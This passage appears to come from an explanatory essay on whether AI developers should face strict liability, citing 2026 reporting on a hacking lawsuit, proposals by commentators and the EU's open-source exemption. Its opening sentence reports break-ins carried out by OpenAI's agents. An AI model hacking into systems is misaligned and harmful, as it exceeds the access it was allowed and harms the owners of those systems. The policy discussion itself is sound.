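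The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 strengthened support for stricter rules. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that they led to a lawsuit against OpenAI and that Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI is still legally unsettled. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts already have a suitable rule, the strict liability that applies to blasting, because advanced AI poses some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

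Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises the objections that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push developers into their customers' businesses. The last could happen because a developer that must pay for harm its customers cause with a model may prefer to run the service itself and control the precautions. That could make the service safer, but it would also leave fewer independent companies able to compete with the developer or find its mistakes. The open-source objection is harder to answer, because a developer that gives a model away has no fees from which to pay damages and can't recall the copies. The EU responds by exempting software that its makers share outside any business, while holding companies liable if they build it into a product they sell.
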